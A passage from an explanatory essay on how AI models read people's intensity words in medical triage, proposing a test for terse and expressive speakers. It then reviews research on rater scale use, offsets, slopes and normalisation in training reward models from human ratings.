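All the misses in free text were recommendations in the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many were same-day conditional recommendations, such as the ketoacidosis advice described earlier. Whether these count as missed emergencies is partly a judgement about the scoring scale. The physician who checked a sample of the answers considered most of them safe.

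The same study shows how easily a rewrite can alter the facts. The language model that rewrote the cases had instructions to add and remove nothing, but a second physician judged that eight of the 60 rewrites changed the content or urgency, including four that softened signs of urgency. The researchers replaced all eight. Without that check, a tester might have blamed the models being tested for responding correctly to a milder case.

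### Whether advice follows new facts

A tester also has to check that advice responds to facts, because advice that never changed would pass any test of tone. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) stopped conversations between nurses and patients at five points and asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to rate the urgency from 1 to 5. The models' final ratings were no better than those they gave after the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint. Removing the first four turns affected accuracy, but removing later turns made almost no difference.

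Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the conversations, and each decided when they had read enough. All three scored above 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct ratings and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The best model scored 0.295 under the same rules. The models could identify warning signs in the later turns when asked, so they seem to have detected those signs but given them too little weight.

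Language models wrote most of these conversations, including the 50 that the clinicians read. But the models also failed to improve on another 50 that clinicians wrote, and turning on their reasoning modes didn't generally help. This is a problem for interpreting intensity words, which tend to come in the opening complaint. If an assistant reads "terrible headache", asks how long the pain took to peak and then gives the answer little weight, the question does little to improve its advice.

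### A proposed test

The following test is a proposal, and nobody seems to have run it as a whole.

1. Collect people's own words together with magnitudes. People with a recent symptom write the message they would send to an assistant. Only afterwards do they say how long the symptom took to peak and what it stopped them doing, so that these questions can't influence their wording. For plans and risks, they give a number out of 100. Some magnitudes can be measured directly, such as a temperature or a waiting time. Each person provides several descriptions, some of which the assistant will see as that person's history.
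2. Hold the facts fixed and vary the words. The tester takes one case and words it as different people would, using the words that those people really used for that magnitude. Clinicians who haven't seen the assistant's answers check that the facts match. When the message states the deciding facts, or the history shows what the speaker's words mean, the advice should be the same for every version.
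3. Hold the words fixed and vary the magnitude. "It came on suddenly" might mean five seconds from one person and ten minutes from another. An assistant that sees only those words can't tell the two apart, so the tester must give it the person's history or let it ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, which avoids the need for a simulated patient. An assistant that gets neither should give advice that is safe for any plausible meaning.
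4. Score missed emergencies and needless alarms separately.
5. Compare the results for terse and expressive speakers. The magnitudes from the first step show who belongs in which group, since a long message isn't necessarily a dramatic one.

One overall score can hide what matters in the fourth step. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 chose the right level of urgency in only 45.5% of cases, but it recognised all 28 emergencies, and its errors on the other 84 cases leaned towards too much urgency. That perfect result is still uncertain evidence, because a model that missed one in ten emergencies would get all 28 right about 5% of the time. To show that an assistant misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a tester would need to try it on about 300 of them without a single miss.

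Here are invented results for an assistant that heard from 1,000 terse and 1,000 expressive speakers. Each group included 100 emergencies. A missed emergency does 100 units of harm and a needless hospital visit does 20, as in the earlier example.

| Speakers | Missed emergencies | Needless alarms | Overall accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 92.5% | 3,900 |
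| Expressive | 2 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90.8% | 2,000 |

The assistant is slightly more accurate for terse people but does them almost twice as much harm. It has learned to treat mild wording as a sign that a problem is not serious, and readers could not tell this from its overall accuracy alone.

Existing studies cover some of these steps fairly well and others hardly at all.

| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What is missing |
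|---|---|---|
| Own words with magnitudes | Breda and colleagues | A check of what each person means by a word |
| Same facts, different words | Gourabathina and colleagues; Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Wording from real speakers with known magnitudes |
| Same words, different magnitudes | Srirag and colleagues; Hua and colleagues, who both add facts in stages | A fixed intensity word whose meaning varies |
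| Separate scores for each kind of error | Bean and colleagues; Gourabathina and colleagues | Enough emergencies to detect rare misses |
| Terse and expressive speakers | None of these studies | The whole comparison |

Messages from people in real emergencies will be the hardest to collect, because those people should be calling an ambulance instead of taking part in a study. Testers could ask patients who have recovered from a haemorrhage what they would have typed when it began. Their memories will be imperfect, and the sample will leave out patients who died or can no longer write. But the survivors' answers would still be better evidence than messages generated by a language model to imitate a frightened person in extreme pain.

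## Reading the ratings that people give to train AI systems

People also use intensity words and scores to judge an AI system's answers, and developers train the system on those judgements. A rater may give an answer 80 out of 100, call a request "completely harmful", or say that one answer is "slightly better" than another. Each rating reflects both the rater's opinion and their scale use, which is how they turn that opinion into a rating. A developer who ignores scale use can misread a rating, much as an assistant can misread a user's "severe".

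### From a judgement to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In their example, from the public dataset PRISM, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that this could have changed. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

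The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, or reward. The language model then learns to write answers that earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The standard formula linking rewards to choices is called the Bradley-Terry model:

chance of preferring answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward 1 − reward 2))

If answer 1's reward is 1 higher than answer 2's, the rater should prefer it 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95% of the time. These percentages depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

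Differences in how people use a scale can distort ratings given as numbers or grades, such as the scores from 0 to 100 that PRISM also asked people to give. They can't distort a plain choice between two answers, because it involves no scale.

### What two raters' scores leave open

Suppose rater A scores two answers 60 and 80, and rater B scores the same answers 30 and 90. Both prefer the second answer, but if the developer pools the raw scores, B's preference counts three times as much, because B's scores are 60 points apart and A's are 20.

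That does little harm while the raters agree. If they disagree about another pair, one rater like B can cancel out three like A. B may deserve that influence, having noticed a serious mistake that A thought trivial, or B may just spread scores more widely. A simple equation shows why the scores can't settle it:

score = offset + slope × felt quality

A rater's offset is where their scores start, and the slope is how far apart those scores are. If A's slope is 1, A feels a difference of 20 between the two answers. Two explanations fit B's scores equally well.

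| Explanation | B's slope | Difference B feels | Difference in B's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| B cares more | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| B uses more of the scale | 3 | 20 | 60 |

Collecting more scores from B doesn't help, because B's scores would be the same if the slope were three times as steep and every felt difference a third as large. For the same reason, an assistant can't tell how strongly someone feels just by counting how often they write "terrible".

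Offsets are easier to deal with if everyone rates everything. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of AI and creative teamwork, four judges scored the same 148 submissions. The strictest judge averaged 3.05 and the most lenient 5.36, so a standard measure of agreement was close to zero, although the judges ranked the teams fairly similarly. The offsets cancelled out in comparisons between teams because every team had the same judges. If each team had been scored by only one of these two judges, a team with the lenient judge would have scored about 2.3 points higher on average than an equally good team with the strict one. Raters of AI answers often see different answers, so the luck of which rater an answer gets can affect the training data.

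Researchers who study exams and essay marking use the many-facet Rasch model for this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to ratings of hateful comments. The model estimates how hateful each comment is, how strict each rater is and how hard each survey question is, then combines these estimates to predict which category a rater will pick. Such models usually assume that a rater is equally strict about everything they rate. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this assumption may be unrealistic. For example, a rater could be strict about insults but relaxed about swearing.

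### An offset and a slope for every rater

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences, then fits a straight line from that model's rewards to each person's scores, which gives each rater a personal offset and slope. Because a line fitted to a few scores is unreliable, PEBS pulls each person's offset and slope towards the average by partial pooling, the weighted average described earlier for learning one user's words.

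Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM raters who had each scored at least six answers. The errors below are root mean squared errors, in points out of 100, on scores withheld from the method.

| Method | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| No correction | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| PEBS | 23.33 |

PEBS cut the error by 8.58% compared with using one line for everyone, but both methods had the same pair accuracy, 0.6834. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model correctly predicts which answer the rater scored higher.

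It could hardly have been otherwise. If a rater's slope is 3 and offset is 10, rewards of 1 and 2 become scores of 13 and 16, and the second answer still wins. In general:

score 2 − score 1 = slope × (reward 2 − reward 1)

The offset has vanished, and a positive slope can stretch or shrink the gap but not reverse it. (One rater's estimated slope was slightly negative, which could have reversed some pairs, but the measured accuracy didn't change.)

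Offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, so they account for most of the 8.58%. Slopes alone reduced it by only 0.74%. PEBS therefore mainly learns that some people score everything higher than others do. This helps predict a person's next score, but an offset doesn't affect which of two answers that person prefers, or by how much.

A rater's offset, the amount by which they score everything too high or too low, matters when a fixed cut-off is applied to the ratings. Suppose a developer treats any request with a harm score above 50 as harmful. If a rater who scores everything 10 points too low gives a request 45, correcting the offset raises the score to 55, and the request counts as harmful.

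Slopes matter when the developer combines ratings from people who disagree. If A prefers answer X by 20 points and B prefers answer Y by 30, Y wins by 10 on the raw scores. If B's slope is three times A's, B's 30 points shrink to 10 on A's scale, and X wins by 10. Correction can therefore change a pooled ranking even though it can't change either person's own ranking. Raj also used corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs and retrained two language models on those pairs. The models' accuracy at predicting the preferences of people outside the training data rose by 8.8 and 12.9 percentage points, though the smaller gain comes from a single training run.

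A PEBS slope shows how strongly a person's scores follow the shared reward model, which mostly reflects what other people like, so it doesn't measure scale use alone. For example, a rater might use the whole scale but want short answers when most people want long ones. Her scores would barely follow the shared rewards, so her slope would be near zero, and PEBS would treat her as if she hardly distinguished between answers, even though she has strong opinions.

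### Where the correction fails

In harder tests, the gain fell to 7.55% when the method predicted people's later scores from their earlier ones, and to 5.88% when it predicted scores from an unseen conversation. A rival method, P-GenRM, which groups similar raters, reached 8.13% in that last test but needs more computation for each prediction.

PEBS also needs at least five ratings from a person before it predicts better than a single line fitted to everyone, and with about three ratings it does worse. PRISM raters' offsets typically differ from the average by about 11 points, while individual scores miss the common line by about 23.5 points, so a few scores can easily give a misleading estimate of a person's offset. Even with all the data, predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters. The method pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, and Raj recommends checking whether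 those people come mainly from minority groups.

PEBS cut the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests were. In some tests with other reward models, however, it raised the error. When Raj trained models to score the coherence of answers, the increase was 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. These failures are weaker evidence about people than they seem, because the "raters" in that test were five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, that human raters had scored. They do show that PEBS can greatly increase the error if a developer applies it to a new reward model without testing it first.

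Demographics predicted very little. Raj compared raters' offsets and slopes with their age, gender, region, education, politics and fluency in English. The only link that remained significant after a correction for multiple tests was between gender and offset, and gender explained under 2% of the variation. A developer who replaced personal corrections with group averages would therefore lose nearly all the benefit. Similarly, an assistant would gain little by guessing how stoical a man is from his sex.

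### Do higher scores mean worse harm?

A straight line can't describe how every rater uses a scale. Some people use only the ends, and others treat 1, 2 and 3 as much the same. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) assumes much less about how people rate. In its model, each item has a true severity, and each rater has a perception function that turns it into a perceived severity. The higher the perceived severity, the likelier a high score. The function can differ between raters in any way, as long as no rater perceives a more severe item as less severe than a milder one.

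Nobody can observe true severity, so the researchers used a yes-or-no reference. In one version, trained raters followed written guidelines and marked each item safe or unsafe. In another, the reference came from other members of the public. The researchers then calculated two measures of responsiveness to severity:

- Monotonic precision area tests whether each step up a rater's scale means a higher chance that the item is unsafe.
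- Weighted recall area is, in effect, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one.

In an invented example, the share of unsafe items rises from 5% to 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% as one rater's score goes from 0 to 4. For another rater, it jumps from 5% at a score of 0 to 60% at a score of 1 and stays there. Both raters' scores help to separate safe items from unsafe ones, but an item that the second rater scores 4 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. The monotonic precision area captures this difference, at 0.73 for the first rater and 0.37 for the second. A reward model trained to treat each step in the second rater's scores as an increase in risk would learn differences in risk that don't exist.

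Mishra and colleagues applied the measures to ratings of AI-generated images by people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision area when compared with the trained raters, but they separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups. For example, the precision measure for sexual images was 0.34 for Latinx raters and 0.45 for white raters, while the recall measure was 0.62 for Latinx raters and 0.64 for white raters.

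The ranking of groups depended on what their ratings were compared with. Judged against the rest of the public, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. The researchers suggest that the public's collective judgement misses harms that Black raters notice and the guidelines cover. The type of harm also mattered, since Latinx and Black raters were the most responsive to images showing bias.

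A low score may therefore mean that a group sees severity differently from the reference, not that its members use the scale badly. Mishra and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the measures to exclude groups. They recommend looking at the items behind a low score and picking the most responsive raters from every group.

These results do not necessarily conflict with Raj's finding that demographics predict little, because the two studies measured different things. Mishra and colleagues took the most common score within each group, which hides the differences between its members. Groups can differ on average even if a person's group is a poor predictor of how that person rates.

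### Raters who contradict themselves

Correcting for how a rater uses the scale works only if the rater uses it consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people in PRISM who had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI offered to help.

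PluriHarms compared requests with similar meanings and reports that 36% of pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. That figure overstates contradiction, because in more than half of the pairs one request really was more harmful than the other. Among pairs that meant the same thing, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

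Some of these contradictions are easy to understand. A rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time. With a routine greeting, the rater may have no opinion at all. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 contradictions about identical exchanges and classified 25 as being of this kind. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a view on the spot.

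No offset or slope can turn 10, 50 and 100 into a consistent opinion. People also have lasting habits, since Raj could predict later PRISM scores better by using earlier ones. But a developer who sees a single score can't tell how much of it comes from habit and how much from mood.

Removing inconsistent raters raises the average harm score. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a sign that unstable ratings make harm look milder than it is. That may be partly right, but a consistency test also favours people who stay at the top of the scale, because someone who gives 100 to everything never contradicts herself. The researchers say it's still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward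 models. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance.

### Turning "slightly better" into a number

Many developers ask raters to say how much better one answer is, using labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". The developers must then decide how large a difference each label represents. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 by adding a margin to the Bradley-Terry formula. With a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", a reward gap of 4 on a "significantly better" pair counts the same in training as a gap of 2 on a "slightly better" pair.

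Other developers have used the labels differently. HelpSteer2, a dataset and method from 2024, gives strong preferences more weight in training. Another approach gives each label a target probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes INF-ORM, in which GPT-4o, rather than a person, chooses the label.

| Scheme | "Slightly better" | "Better" | "Significantly" or "much better" | What the number does |
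|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Demands a larger reward gap |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Multiplies the pair's weight in training |
| Target probabilities | 75% | 85% | 95% | Sets how often the better answer should win |
| INF-ORM | 1 | 3 | 10 | Multiplies the pair's weight in training |

The developers chose by hand how much weight each rating gets. A pair of responses in which one was rated "much better" gets ten times the weight of a "slightly better" pair in INF-ORM and three times in HelpSteer2, and there is no way to tell from the raters' answers which ratio is right.

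Afsharrad and colleagues learn the values from data instead. Their reward model learns the rewards and the cut-offs along the reward gap together. For example, raters might tend to say "slightly better" for gaps between 0.5 and 1.5, and "better" for gaps between 1.5 and 3. On 448 new pairs, the model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one step 72.5% of the time. The best of the older kinds of reward model they tested, with cut-offs added after training, got 16.1% exactly right.

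The benefit for choosing the better answer is less clear. Afsharrad and colleagues tested their most effective version against other methods in 12 combinations of training data, language model and benchmark. That version scored highest overall in seven, and a hand-set scheme scored highest in four of the other five.

The learned cut-offs largely correct for an error that all raters share. When the researchers moved every label by one step, performance hardly changed, because the cut-offs adjusted. But the model uses the same cut-offs for every rater. If A says "slightly better" where B would say "much better", the cut-offs end up somewhere between the two and are wrong for both. The same problem would arise from using the average meaning of "likely" for two people who mean 55% and 90%.

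Personal cut-offs would be the natural next step, but developers need to know which rater gave each label, and the HelpSteer2 release doesn't include that information. PEBS isn't a ready replacement. On MultiPref, where people chose from five grades of preference, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

A more cautious option is to use grades only for their order. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) trains simulated robots with labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and assumes only that anything "good" beats anything "neutral", so nobody has to decide by how much. Grades can also show that two options were both bad, which a comparison between them cannot. But the assumption breaks down when a developer pools raters with different standards, since a strict rater's "neutral" may be better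 than a lenient rater's "good".

### Giving everyone the same reference points

Survey researchers have two ways to correct for differences in how people use rating scales, and both could work for AI ratings. An anchoring vignette is a short description of a case that everyone rates in addition to answering the real question. In a health survey, people might first rate the mobility of a fictional man who gets breathless on the stairs, then rate their own. With a calibration question, everyone uses the same scale to rate something simple, such as how dark a grey circle is.

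For AI ratings, the vignettes could be reference answers that every rater scores. Suppose A and B both score a mediocre reference answer and an excellent one. The developer can then measure each preference against the rater's own reference gap:

adjusted preference = gap between the two answers / gap between the reference answers

Suppose rater A prefers one answer to another by 20 points, and rater B prefers it by 60. We can compare these preferences by dividing each by the gap between that rater's scores for two reference answers. If A scores the reference answers 60 and 90, A's preference becomes 20 / 30, or 0.67. If B scores them 10 and 100, B's becomes 60 / 90, which is also 0.67, so B was just using more of the scale. But if B scores them 60 and 90, as A did, B's preference becomes 60 / 30, or 2, and B does seem to feel three times as strongly as A about this pair.

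The method assumes that each person uses the scale the same way for the reference answers as for everything else, and that everyone sees the same difference between the reference answers. A grey circle makes the second assumption safer, because most people see roughly the same shade, but it makes the first riskier, because someone may give high scores sparingly for greyness and generously for danger. Vignettes about the real subject make the first assumption safer, but people may interpret them differently.

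Reference answers avoid the main difficulty with comparing pain ratings, because all the raters can read the same text, whereas nobody can give two people the same headache. But raters may still care about the text to different degrees. If B cares three times as much as A about the quality of every answer, B will also spread the reference answers three times as far apart, and the formula will treat this as a difference in how they use the scale. It can detect that B cares unusually strongly about one pair, but not that B cares more about every answer.

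Showing raters some of the reference answers twice can also reveal which raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small set of items, which takes far less work than repeating everything.

### What normalising can erase

A common shortcut, called normalising, needs no reference answers. The developer divides each rater's scores by how much that rater's scores usually vary, so that everyone's scores have the same spread. A's and B's preferences then count equally if the two answers are typical of what they rate.

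The objection to normalising is that B may really have cared more. Suppose B is a nurse who sees that the first answer recommends a dangerous dose, while A notices only that it's badly written. Normalising hides only part of this difference if B rates many kinds of answers, because the dangerous one will still stand out from B's usual scores. It hides much more if B rates only medical answers and A rates only poems, because a typical medical mistake then counts as much as a typical clumsy rhyme. Calculating the spread of each rater's scores from a shared set of answers would reduce this problem.

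Raj's results give the objection some support. They suggest that the variation in PRISM slopes comes mostly from differences in raters' values and very little from random noise, so a developer who removed those differences could be removing opinions. But a rater who consistently used the whole scale would also produce a slope distinguishable from noise, so the results can't show how much of the variation is strength of feeling.

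When raters only compare answers, they pick a winner without using a scale, so their choices don't record how strongly they prefer it. If three people slightly prefer an answer for its style and the nurse rejects it because of the dose, the dangerous answer wins by three votes to one. Using only comparisons therefore doesn't avoid the dispute, because counting every preference equally is itself a judgement about how much each one matters.

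*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that this loss can't be repaired afterwards. In the paper's example, one model fixes a serious medical error and another improves the style of two other answers. A tally of comparisons favours the second model by two to one. Two people could agree on which answer is better in every pair, even if one cares most about the medical error and the other about style. Their comparisons would be identical, so any method that trains on them would have to give both people the same model, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

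The Bradley-Terry formula is meant to estimate how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would reject an answer with a spelling mistake, or one with dangerous medical advice, so the formula would treat the two flaws as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so there is no frequency to measure.

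One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay for the better answer, since five dollars is worth five times as much as one. Raters gave these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers and took only about 6% to 10% longer than with plain comparisons. In a small test of 401 cases, training on the amounts picked the rater's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons.

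Asking for dollar amounts doesn't remove differences in how raters use the scale, though. One rater may offer $50 as casually as another offers $5, especially since the amounts were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum therefore divide each rater's amounts by that rater's usual spread, which is the same normalising step. They justify it by noting that multiplying all of one person's values by the same number doesn't change what that person prefers. But using a different multiplier for each person does change whose preferences win when people disagree. Their proof covers only one set of preferences, the developer's, so it doesn't show how to weigh A against B.

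No formula can settle how much each person's feelings should count, so developers should at least state which choice they have made. Correcting offsets is fairly safe for ranking answers if the raters saw similar answers. Correcting slopes needs more care, because a slope may contain real strength of feeling. When an answer could injure someone, it is better not to rely on strength of feeling at all. Developers can instead ask raters what harm the answer could cause and have someone qualified check their replies. A dangerous dose then counts as dangerous whether the nurse who spotted it scored the answer 30 or 60.
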